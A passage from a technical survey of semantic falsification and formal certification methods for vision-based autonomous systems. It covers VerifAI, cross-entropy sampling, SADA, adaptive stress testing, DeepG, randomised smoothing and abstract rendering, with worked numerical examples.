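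In one test, a simulated car had to drive around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search varied the positions and orientations of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and hit the vehicle. A test with only grey and white vehicles would have missed this failure.

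In this first version, VerifAI sampled from a Scenic program's fixed distribution regardless of the scores. Researchers later extended Scenic to let active samplers choose values within a program, as *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports. They applied the extension to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft on the ground, using a flight simulator to render the camera images and compute the aircraft's motion.

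### Turning a specification into a score

An active sampler needs more than a pass or a fail. If a hundred runs all pass, the sampler has no reason to prefer one part of the semantic space to another. The monitor therefore measures by how much a run satisfies or violates its specification. For signal temporal logic and similar notations, the rules are:

- a comparison such as dist(t) ≥ 2 scores dist(t) − 2
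- "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" the higher
- "always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" the highest
- "not" reverses the sign

For the specification "always at least 2 metres away", a run's score is therefore the smallest distance during the run minus 2. Three runs with smallest distances of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.5 metres score 3.0, 0.6 and −0.5. A negative score means a violation. The first two runs pass, but the second comes much closer to failing.

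The scores can mislead when a specification combines different quantities. For example, a specification might require a car to stay at least 2 metres from obstacles and never brake harder than 6 m/s². The overall score is the smaller of two margins, one in metres and the other in m/s², so the choice of units can change which scene the sampler ranks as worse, just as it can change which scenes count as neighbours.

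Active sampling also works best when the score falls gradually as scenes get closer to a failure. The network might miss the cones only when the vehicle is orange. Grey and white vehicles may then produce almost the same score, so the sampler would find orange only by chance.

### One cross-entropy update

Suppose those three runs differed only in the sun's height above the horizon, which the sampler drew from a normal distribution with a mean of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 10 degrees.

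| Height of the sun | Smallest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | 5.0 m | 3.0 |
| 25° | 2.6 m | 0.6 |
| 15° | 1.5 m | −0.5 |

The sampler keeps the runs with the lowest scores, here the last two, and fits a new distribution to them:

new mean = (25 + 15) / 2 = 20

new standard deviation = √( ((25 − 20)² + (15 − 20)²) / 2 ) = 5

This is the normal distribution under which the two selected heights are most probable. Finding it minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, which gives the method its name. Half of the next scenes will have the sun below 20 degrees, compared with about 16% before.

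A real search would use many more runs per update, because two are too few to estimate the spread well. If the standard deviation shrinks too quickly, the sampler will keep testing almost the same scene and miss failures elsewhere, for example with the sun overhead. A common remedy is to move only part of the way to the new values. For unordered parameters such as weather, the sampler adjusts the probability of each option. If it rained in both selected runs, a full update would set the probability of clear weather to zero, so partial updates matter here too.

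### Adding failures to the training data

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi and colleagues tested whether failures from different samplers are useful for training. They trained the detector SqueezeDet on 1,500 road scenes that their generator had pasted together. It achieved precision and recall above 98% on 750 new random images. For each sampler, they then collected 1,500 images that the detector got wrong, added half to the training set and kept the other half for testing.

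The baseline method cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original training images. The table shows each method's average gain over the original detector, in percentage points, across five test sets of failures.

| Training images added | Gain in precision | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped, flipped and blurred | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failures from random sampling | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Random failures at least 0.5 apart | 14.9 | 14.3 |
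| Failures from the Halton sequence | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| Failures from cross-entropy sampling | 16.1 | 6.2 |

(Dreossi and colleagues give 14.57 for the Halton sequence's gain in recall, but their detailed results average to 13.3.)

Training on failures clearly worked better than altering the old images. The active sampler found the most difficult scenes, on which the original detector had a precision of 37%, compared with 62% on failures from random sampling. But the failures it found were less useful for improving recall. A likely reason, according to the VerifAI paper, is that active samplers tend to produce less varied counterexamples than passive ones.

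The comparison doesn't include a training set with 750 ordinary new images from the same generator, so some of the gain may have come from having more distinct scenes, whether or not the detector had failed on them. Because all the training and test images came from that generator, the experiment also doesn't show that the detector improved on photographs.

The error table reduced the number of images needed. With 250 images that Dreossi and colleagues generated from patterns in the table, the detector reached a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1% on a mixed set of failures. With 750 failures from random sampling, it reached 77.0% and 88.2%.

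They also repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. Finding enough failures took about 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. They treat the growing search time as an informal sign that the detector had become more reliable. The search time is evidence only about failures that random sampling can find in this generator.

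### Training a network to produce failures

In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2018) trained a neural network to propose scenes in which the system under test fails. They call any system under test, such as a detector or a driving program, an agent, and give each run a score Q that is high when the agent does well. They seek the set of all scenes θ with Q(θ) ≤ ε, where ε is the failure threshold.

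Their method adapts the generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. Usually the generator G learns to produce images that the discriminator D cannot tell from real ones. Here it learns to produce scene parameters that resemble known failures. To obtain these, the program draws N random scenes, runs the agent in each and keeps a set S of the 100 with the lowest scores. The two networks then train on:

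min over G, max over D: E_{θ∼S}[ log D(θ) ] + E_z[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

D(θ) is the discriminator's estimate that θ came from S, and z is random noise that G turns into scene parameters. No step needs gradients from the agent or the simulator. In an optional step called boosting, the program adds the generator's scenes to the random ones, selects the worst 100 again and trains a new generator on them.

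Hamdi and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The YOLOv3 detector had to recognise objects from 12 categories in scenes with eight parameters, including the camera's angle and distance and the direction of the light. A driving policy had to complete routes in the simulator CARLA while the search varied the weather and the height and tilt of the camera. This policy was trained end to end, meaning a single network turned camera images into driving commands. A drone had to fly through gates on race tracks whose shape depended on three to five points. The table shows how often each method's proposed scenes made the agent fail.

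| Method | Detection | Driving straight | One turn | Driving between random points | Drone, five-point tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 45.7% | 8% | 18% | 48% | 16% |
| Gaussian process regression | 45.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 56.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Generator | 74.5% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Generator with boosting | 80.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

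Gaussian process regression fits a smooth function to the scores of the random scenes and picks new scenes with low predicted scores. It did as well as the generator in the driving task, which had only three parameters, but the generator did clearly better in the tasks with more parameters. Hamdi and colleagues did not use Bayesian optimisation for driving or drones because it runs scenes one after another and each run is slow. Each data point in the driving task took 15 minutes to simulate, so the 1,000 random scenes took 250 hours.

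Weather affected the driving policy least, while small changes in the camera's height and tilt often made it fail. The detector did worst on objects seen from above, at the front or rear. The drone failed on tracks with sharp turns. When the three-point tracks could not turn sharply enough, the generator placed the gates very close together.

A generator can have a high failure rate without covering all the failures. One that produced the same failing scene every time would score 100%. Hamdi and colleagues checked that the parameters varied and that generated scenes differed from the nearest ones in S, the 100 worst scenes used to train the generator. But more than a third of the 20,000 random scenes for an average category fooled the detector, so S contained less than 2% of the known failures. Hamdi and colleagues argue that a larger S would bring the generator closer to the full set of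 failures. With only 100 examples, it mostly learns the most extreme ones.

### When the worst scene almost never happens

A search for the lowest score can also lead engineers to the wrong problem. Suppose a car crashes at full speed when an orange vehicle stands behind cones in snow at dusk, which happens on one trip in ten million. The car also scrapes parked cars in the rain, on one trip in ten thousand. A falsifier that minimises the score will report the high-speed crash, although the scrape happens a thousand times as often. Engineers may still want to fix the crash first because it could kill someone, but they need both probabilities to decide.

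Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. At each step of a run, a reinforcement learning program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading or a sudden movement by a pedestrian. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. In the standard version, which *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains, the reward has three parts:

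- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability at each ordinary step
- a constant, usually 0, when a failure occurs
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d measures how far the run was from one

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most probable one. One disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about −6.9, and so do ten in a row with a probability of one half each. A single large sensor error can therefore be as likely a cause as a series of small ones. The penalty d needs a suitable scale. If d were just the distance from a collision in metres, a safe run of ordinary steps that ended 3 metres away would earn about −3 and score higher than both of these failures.

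Researchers first used adaptive stress testing on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that they found several kinds of near collision and told the developers, and that the results became part of the case for certifying the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a later test on simulated cars, in which deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, an older way of exploring sequences of choices, and did so more efficiently. According to the paper, the models of sensors and pedestrians still needed to be more realistic.

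A single likely failure doesn't show how often the system fails overall. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, estimated the total probability of an accident for a complete driving system, including its neural networks. They used importance sampling, which tests dangerous scenes more often than they occur and then corrects for this. If p is the distribution of real scenes and q the one used for sampling, then:

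P = E_{θ∼q}[ 1{failure at θ} · p(θ) / q(θ) ]

Suppose heavy rain occurs on 1% of trips, but the tester uses it in half of 1,000 runs. If 100 of the 500 rainy runs fail and none of the other 500 do, each failure gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%. A thousand runs drawn directly from real traffic would contain about two failures, too few for a reliable estimate. The cross-entropy method can choose the sampling distribution q automatically by shifting it towards scenes where the system fails. On a simulated highway, O'Kelly and colleagues' adaptive sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than sampling directly from traffic.

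### What a tester must know about traffic

All of these probabilities depend on p. In the rain example, if heavy rain actually occurs on 3% of trips, the correct answer is 0.6% instead of 0.2%. The tester needs to know how often conditions occur together as well as how common each one is, since drivers leave longer gaps in fog and the sun is rarely bright during heavy rain. Rare combinations matter most for safety, but traffic recordings contain the fewest examples of them.

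A Scenic program doesn't automatically reflect how common different scenes are on real roads. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, car colours followed real statistics, but each of the 13 car models was equally likely. The failure rate on a program's scenes applies to a real road only if the program was built to match that road.

Some parameters, such as camera height, are also fixed for a particular vehicle. SADA's driving policy was sensitive to this height. A poor height may be rare among all possible cars, but if a manufacturer chooses it, its cars will have the problem on every trip.

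When scene parameters are continuous, the most likely failure can depend on how the tester describes the scene. Any exact distance has a probability of zero, so the search has to compare probability densities, and using the logarithm of a distance instead of the distance in metres can change which failure has the highest density. The total probability of failure doesn't depend on this choice, so it is a safer number for comparing two systems.

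### Generating the scenarios as well

A person writes the scenario and VerifAI varies its details, so the search will never test two cars changing lanes at the same time if nobody has thought of that scenario. Scenic programs can now describe how road users behave, but a person still has to write each one. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that follows its lane and changes lanes when the vehicle ahead comes closer than a random distance between 1 and 15 metres. The paper uses such programs to find matching scenes in recorded data.

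In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) generate the scenarios automatically from a simplified model of a highway, in which cars occupy lanes and can perform manoeuvres such as lane changes. They also define a coverage criterion, a rule for which combinations of manoeuvres the tests must include. If two cars near the car under test can each stay in lane, move left or move right at three successive moments, there are 9 combinations at each moment and 9³ = 729 sequences, which would be tedious to write by hand.

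Their program produces each scenario by using a model checker, which examines every behaviour of a formal model, to try to prove that the scenario is impossible. If the scenario is possible, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of manoeuvres that produces it. The program then fills in the details. For instance, it turns "dusk" into an exact time between 16:00 and 22:00, drawn at random or with Bayesian optimisation. CARLA simulates the result with driving agents that other researchers have shared through the simulator's public competition.

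The monitor checks whether the run satisfied the safety requirement and whether the planned scenario took place. The second check is needed because the car under test can change what happens. If it brakes early, another car may never cut in front of it as planned. The run is then safe, but it hasn't tested the car's reaction to the manoeuvre. Goyal and colleagues count such a run separately from a real pass and treat it as a sign that the simplified model may need correcting. VerifAI's monitor scores runs only against the specification.

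Tests that cover every sequence of manoeuvres can still miss perception errors. The network that missed cones in front of an orange vehicle would pass a test of the same manoeuvre with a white vehicle. To find both kinds of failure, a tester must also search the colours, lighting and camera positions within each generated scenario, so each of the 729 sequences would need many runs.

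## Proving the absence of failures over a range of scenes, 2019 to 2026

Even a very fine search can miss failures between the scenes it tries. In an example from Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, an attacker tries a million rotation angles between 0 and 90 degrees, and the classifier may still fail between 30 degrees and the next angle, 30.00009 degrees. A certificate rules this out. It is a proof that no scene in a stated range causes a failure, whether or not anyone has rendered that scene. For a classifier, the statement to prove is:

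min over θ in the range: s_c(R(θ)) − s_j(R(θ)) > 0, for every wrong label j

Here s_c is the network's score for the correct label and s_j is its score for label j.

A search that finds a failure puts an upper limit on the safe range, and a certificate puts a lower limit on it. For example, if a certificate covers angles up to 15 degrees and a search finds a failure at 37 degrees, the safe range ends somewhere between the two, but neither result shows where.

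Some parameters, such as shifts of a picture by whole pixels, take only a limited number of values, so every value can be checked without special mathematics. Mohapatra and colleagues checked all such shifts for small images in about a second. But rotation, lighting and distance vary continuously, so a proof has to cover infinitely many values at once.

### Two pixels and one brightness setting

A small invented example shows why a range of scenes can be easier to certify than a range of pixel values. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and a classifier answers "car" whenever this score is positive:

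s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.2

The original image scores 0.3. Multiplying both pixels by a brightness factor b between 0.8 and 1.2 makes each pixel 0.5b and the score 0.5b − 0.2. The score is lowest at b = 0.8, where it is 0.2, so the answer is "car" at every brightness in the range.

A verifier for pixel perturbations needs a limit for each pixel instead. The brightened and darkened images all have pixel values between 0.4 and 0.6, so they fit in a box of radius 0.1 around the original. But the box also contains the image with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, which scores −0.2. A brightness change can't produce this image, because it never darkens one pixel while brightening the other, but the image still makes a proof for the box impossible.

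### Carrying bounds through the network

Mohapatra and colleagues built a tool, Semantify-NN, that turns the change of scene into extra layers of the network. Their formula for a pixel x after a change of contrast c and brightness b is:

x′ = min(max((1 + c)·x + b, 0), 1)

Ordinary network layers can compute this because they consist of weighted sums and the function max(0, z), known as ReLU. Adding these layers in front of the classifier produces a slightly larger network whose inputs are c and b. Existing verifiers for small changes to a network's input then work on brightness and contrast without modification.

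These verifiers compute bounds layer by layer. Weighted sums are easy to bound, but ReLU, max(0, z), has a bend at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If z is between −1 and 3, ReLU lies between the lines z and ¾(z + 1). At z = 0 the true value is 0, but the upper line allows 0.75. Such errors add up over the layers, so the verifier may fail to prove a true claim, but any claim it does prove is true. Splitting the range into smaller pieces brings the lines closer to ReLU but takes more computation.

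The table shows average results over 200 test images for changes of hue, measured in degrees around the colour wheel, and for rotations.

| Change and type of image | Certified, extra layers only | Certified, with splitting | Smallest failure found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, small photographs | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| Hue, traffic signs | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Rotation, small photographs | 0.006° | 14.8° | 37.5° |
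| Rotation, traffic signs | 0.04° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

A pixel box around the same hue changes certified only 0.2 degrees for the photographs and 0.9 degrees for the signs. But the networks were small, and those for photographs had a test accuracy of only 60 to 70%. Mohapatra and colleagues also tested each image against only one randomly chosen wrong label, so the range over which the network cannot choose any wrong label may be narrower.

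Rotation is difficult because each pixel of the turned picture is a weighted average of nearby original pixels. The weight of any one original pixel is zero at most angles and rises and falls within a very small range, so straight lines enclose it poorly. More basically, a verifier of this type also proves its result for all mixtures of the images in the range. Overlaying a handwritten 1 with the same 1 after a quarter turn gives a cross, so no such verifier could certify the whole quarter turn in one pass. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore certified half a degree at a time, dividing each half degree into 100 parts that shared most of the computation.

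Balunović and colleagues published DeepG in 2019. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that DeepG takes a range of geometric parameters, computes a set that contains every resulting image, and passes that set to a network verifier called DeepPoly. To compute the set, DeepG fits a linear lower and upper bound to each pixel at sampled parameter values, then widens these bounds to cover the values between the samples.

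The widening depends on a limit on how fast a pixel's value can change, called a Lipschitz constant. If a pixel changes by at most 0.02 per degree and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, no angle is more than 0.05 degrees from a sample, so the pixel differs from its nearest sampled value by at most 0.001. This limit allows a finite number of samples to support a proof about a continuous range, which a grid search cannot do because it lacks such a limit.

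Later work made geometric proofs faster and extended them to a moving camera. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) describes a verifier that runs on graphics processors and is 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones. It was fast enough for the researchers to use during training, and they also applied it to a driving network. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) reports tighter bounds and faster computation with Super-DeepG, a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

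Moving a camera changes an image in ways that rotating a photograph does not. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) models camera movement with homographies, the formulas for how a flat surface changes in an image when the camera moves. These formulas give each pixel value directly from the camera's pose, and the verifier bounds those values. The paper applies the method to a runway classifier and reports that camera motion exposed practical weaknesses. Runways suit the method because they are nearly flat, but a single homography cannot describe a street with parked cars.

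### Certifying a vote over random changes

Verifiers that follow bounds through every layer become slow or produce loose bounds on large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It applies many random changes to an image, classifies each version and returns the label with the highest average score. The certificate applies to this averaged result, not to the network's answer on a single image.

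Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, add the noise to the parameters of a transformation, such as the brightness setting. This works directly when two changes in a row equal one larger change. Brightening by α and then by β, for example, is the same as brightening by α + β. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the vote is certain to stay the same for every change α that satisfies:

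|α| < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's probability, p_B is an upper bound on any other label's, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Brightening the image only shifts the distribution of its noisy versions. The old and new distributions overlap, so the vote cannot change abruptly. A shift of one standard deviation can reduce a 90% majority to 61% at worst, and reducing it to 50% takes a brightness shift of at least 0.38, or 1.28 standard deviations.

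Rotation doesn't follow the rule for adding changes. Turning a digital image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 30 degrees, because the program has to interpolate between pixels each time. For rotation and scaling, Li, Rimanic and colleagues add noise to the pixels instead. For rotation, they certify a small ball of images around the image at each of many sampled angles, then use a Lipschitz constant to prove that every angle in between gives an image inside one of the balls. For small photographs they used 556 main angles, with 200 finer samples in each interval to tighten the bound.

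The table shows the share of 500 test images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly, with a certificate that the label stays correct over the whole range. The last column shows how often an ordinary ImageNet classifier stayed correct under the strongest attacks tried.

| Change | Range | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Certified, ImageNet | Ordinary ImageNet network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
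| Brightness | ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 82.4% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

Smoothing gives both a proof and a much better classifier for brightness and contrast, but the case for it is weaker for rotation and scaling. Under the same attacks, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was 37.8% accurate on rotated images, about the same as the ordinary classifier, and 36.4% on scaled images, well below the ordinary one. A better attack might lower the ordinary classifier's accuracy further, an uncertainty that a certificate removes.

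In the same comparison, DeepG certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, close to smoothing's 70.6%. It certified only 10.6% at 30 degrees and none for scaling by up to 30%. But DeepG's proof is exact and covers the network's own answer. Smoothing estimates p_A from up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Smoothing's certificate also covers only the vote, so a system that relies on it must run the network many times for each camera picture. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex transformations and reports results similar to TSS's on simple ones.

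Hu and colleagues brought smoothing closer to a change of scene with camera-motion smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over small random camera movements. A 3D model supplies the image from each position. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) lists this method among those that provide certificates for camera perturbations, and extends the idea from a classifier's label to a robot's actions.

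The group's indoor dataset, MetaRoom, later became a test for exact verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes networks with four or six layers that classify images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 categories. The camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A turn that small would shift a picture about 60 degrees wide by roughly a four-thousandth of a pixel. These ranges show how hard exact proofs about camera movement still were, but they do not show the limit of smoothing, because the competition chose ranges that exact verifiers could attempt.

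### Bounding every image a renderer can produce

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute bounds on the renderer's output for a continuous range of camera poses. The bounds are two images, one dark and one bright. Every pixel of every image that the renderer could produce in that range lies between the corresponding pixels of these two. The scenes are Gaussian splats, which represent objects as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs.

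The ordinary renderer moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, computes its opacity at each pixel and blends the colours from front to back. The program follows the same steps for a range of camera positions, computing linear lower and upper bounds on each intermediate result instead of a single value, much as a network verifier does for each layer.

Blending causes the most interesting difficulty. The renderer sorts the blobs by distance, but when the camera's position is uncertain, several blobs could be the nearest. Counting all of them as the nearest adds up their colours and can turn a pixel white. Li, Ji and colleagues avoid sorting by comparing the blobs in pairs:

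colour = Σᵢ aᵢ cᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ · 1{blob j is nearer than blob i})

Here aᵢ is the opacity of blob i at the pixel and cᵢ is its colour. The formula gives the same colour as sorting when the distances are known, and tighter bounds than sorting when they are not. In an example with three blobs, the upper bound on one pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, just above the highest value in random samples, 0.574.

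Another difficult step is inverting the matrix that describes a blob's shape. For long, thin blobs, a tiny uncertainty in the matrix becomes huge in its inverse. The program replaces most of the division with a series of additions and multiplications, and bounds the remainder. Retraining the scene with a penalty on thin blobs also helped.

Li, Ji and colleagues measured how loose the bounds were as the distance between a pixel's lower and upper colour, averaged over the image. The distance is 0 if the colour is certain and 1.73 if it could be anything from black to white. The last column gives the same measure for randomly sampled camera poses.

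| Scene | Number of blobs | Camera range | Pieces | Time | Computed gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 units along one axis | 200 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.1 units in each direction | 20 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.3 radians (17°) about one axis | 60 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 0.05 units along one axis | 1 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
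| Airport | 878,217 | 0.001 radians (0.06°) about one axis | 1 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

When the program split the range into many pieces, the computed gap was between 1.4 and 2.7 times the sampled one. Without splitting, it was 14 times the sampled gap for the garden and 20 times for the airport. Sampling misses some extreme colours, so the true ratios are somewhat smaller. The images were also tiny, from 72 by 72 to 160 by 160 pixels. In every row except the airport, the bounds for at least one pixel ran from black to white.

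An earlier method for scenes made of triangles, by Habeeb and colleagues, was 2 to 14 times slower than the newer one in most tests and could not handle a turning camera. But when the camera moved farther, the earlier method had a smaller average gap than the newer one, 0.12 compared with 0.30 in one city scene.

The program also accepts uncertainty about the scene. Li, Ji and colleagues varied the red value of two trees by up to 0.5, moved the trees by up to a metre and changed their opacity. A tester could use this, for example, to cover a parked car of unknown colour. None of these trials varied the sun or the weather.

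The study computes bounds on the images but does not pass them to a network verifier, and it leaves the verification of a complete control loop to future work. Passing the bounds to a verifier could bring back the problem in the two-pixel example. The bounds give each pixel its own range and do not record which values occur together, so a verifier that receives only the bounds must also cover images in which one side of a car has moved and the other has not. Li, Ji and colleagues mention tracking these connections between pixels as future work. The study of homographies does carry its pixel bounds through to a classifier, but it does not use a general 3D renderer.

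### Guarantees for the whole machine

Certifying a vision model's label does not show that a vehicle will stop in time. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address this problem by measuring how often a vision model misjudges the machine's position, then calculating how those errors affect the control loop. Their method does not require bounds on the images.

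One method divides all possible states of the machine into tiles and collects many position estimates in each. From these, it computes a confidence interval for the probability of each size of error. For example, if the model overestimates the position in 10 of 100 pictures from one tile, the true probability might be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. A probabilistic model checker then assumes the most harmful probabilities that these intervals allow and computes the chance that the machine still meets its specification.

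The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the machine meets its specification with probability at least 1 − β. To apply this guarantee in a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect fresh data there and estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that the new error rates fall within the old intervals.

In one simulated task, an agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. It succeeded in every test run in the familiar environment, but its guaranteed success rate was between 69% and 84%, depending on the starting point. The guaranteed rate also depended heavily on the size of the tiles. In a separate small test, halving the tiles' width raised the rate from 3.6% to 99.98% with no change to the agent.

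The other task was a standard control problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill, with a vision model estimating its position from noisy pictures. Peper and colleagues give a guarantee of 99.91% for two starting points. In both, the car is already near the top and moving at or close to full speed. It could reach the goal from the farther one in about four steps, so the guarantee does not cover the difficult part of the task.

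The check on new environments worked well in the first task. The confidence 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four familiar cases, and it was zero in ten altered ones. But the alterations were severe, because the agent succeeded in at most 51% of runs, and the researchers left out milder cases that they could not classify with certainty. They also report the median confidence over all tiles, while the formal guarantee applies to their most conservative method. The environments differed in the noise or bias of the measurements, so the results give little evidence of how the check would handle a change of weather or lighting.

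### What the proofs take for granted

Every certificate assumes that the renderer or formula produces the same images as the camera. TSS, for instance, models brightness by adding a constant to every pixel, but a real camera cannot record anything brighter than white. When it rotates an image, it also blacks out everything outside a central circle. The proofs are correct for these operations but may not cover a real picture.

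One remedy is to certify a margin around every computed image. Li, Rimanic and colleagues did this for rotation combined with brightness changes, and certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, from 26.8% to 26.6%. But the margin was a Euclidean distance of 0.05 over about 150,000 pixel values. If the error is spread evenly, each value can be wrong by about a thirtieth of one brightness level out of 255, and even a very good renderer makes larger errors than that.

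The scene model has to be correct too. If a splat scene lacks a lamp post that stands on the real street, the bounds cover only views of the street without it. The penalty on thin blobs could cause such errors, because it changes the scene to make verification easier, and wires and railings are thin. Peper and colleagues consider splats promising for realistic simulation, but say it is still an open question whether abstractions built on them are sound.

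Finally, someone has to choose the range, and a certificate holds only within it. One for 30 degrees does not cover 31 degrees, and one for a moving camera does not cover rain. The probabilistic guarantee similarly requires the collected data to represent the conditions in which the machine will operate.

### Certified ranges and searched ranges

Searches cover far more of the semantic space than certificates do, as a comparison of typical studies shows.

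| Study | Type of result | What varies | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Rimanic and colleagues | Certificate for a vote | Rotation of a flat photograph | ±30° |
| VNN-COMP 2025 | Benchmark for exact certificates | Turn of the camera | about 0.00025° |
| Li, Ji and colleagues | Bounds on images only | Turn of the camera | 0.06° to 17° |
| Jain and colleagues | Search | Rotation of a 3D object | up to 43° |
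| Alcorn and colleagues | Search | Pose of a 3D object | every angle |
| Hamdi and colleagues | Search | Eight parameters, including camera and light | wide ranges |

In Alcorn and colleagues' tests, turns of 8 to 10 degrees typically caused failures. Those turns are more than 30,000 times as large as the one in the VNN-COMP benchmark. The objects, networks and types of rotation differ, but those differences could not make up for a factor that large. An exact certificate for a turn as small as the benchmark's would not rule out the failures that searches find.

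Proofs for flat photographs cover similar ranges, and their results are easier to compare with those of a search. Engstrom and colleagues' best classifiers kept 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet against a grid search over rotations and shifts. Li, Rimanic and colleagues certified 63.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on ImageNet for rotation alone. Some of the gap may come from differences in training, and some from failures that the grid search missed.

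The difference between search and verification grows with the number of parameters. A search can sample combinations of parameter values, but a verifier that relies on splitting has to cover every combination of pieces, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with each added parameter. The bulldozer scene needed 60 pieces for a turn about one axis, at 2.3 minutes each. If each of the six numbers in a camera's pose needed as many, there would be about 47 billion pieces, and the same computer would take roughly 200,000 years to verify them.

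## Learned scene models and tests of vision-language models, 2019 to 2026

A search through a renderer needs a 3D model of the object, and good models were scarce. Alcorn and colleagues had worked with only 30. ShapeNet offers many more, but Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) did not use it in *ViewFool* because its objects lack realistic textures. Artificial-looking objects weaken a test because a classifier trained on photographs may react to the plastic look of a bus rather than its angle. From 2019, researchers increasingly replaced hand-built models with models that a neural network learns from photographs. These produce more natural images, and anything that can be photographed becomes a possible test object. But the network has to infer whatever the photographs do not show, and a search may end up in regions where the learned model is inaccurate.

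### Editing the attributes of a photograph

The earliest of these methods edited existing photographs. A generator G takes a photograph x and a list of attributes a, such as a person's hair colour or the weather in a street, and produces a new photograph with those attributes. The attributes play the part of the scene parameters:

choose a to maximise L(F(G(x, a)))

In 2019, Joshi and colleagues used a search of this kind to fool face classifiers. SemanticAdv, a method from the same year, altered chosen attributes of a face to mislead programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Because the generator is a neural network, the search can use its gradients, and researchers don't have to model hair or snow by hand.

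An edit can change the correct answer, though. If a classifier estimates age and the generator adds grey hair and wrinkles, a higher estimate is reasonable. Enough snow on a street may leave no visible lane marking to detect. The search tends to produce such edits because they raise the loss just as real errors do, so someone has to check that the original label still applies.

Attributes that occur together in a generator's training photographs also tend to change together in its images. If most of the grey-haired people in those photographs are old, the generator may add wrinkles when the search is meant to change only the hair colour. The tester then attributes the classifier's failure to grey hair, when the wrinkles may have caused it. This undermines one of the main advantages of semantic search, which is that it identifies the attribute behind a failure. An attribute such as "snowy"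 is also harder to reproduce than a camera angle in degrees, which anyone can measure and set.

### Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splats

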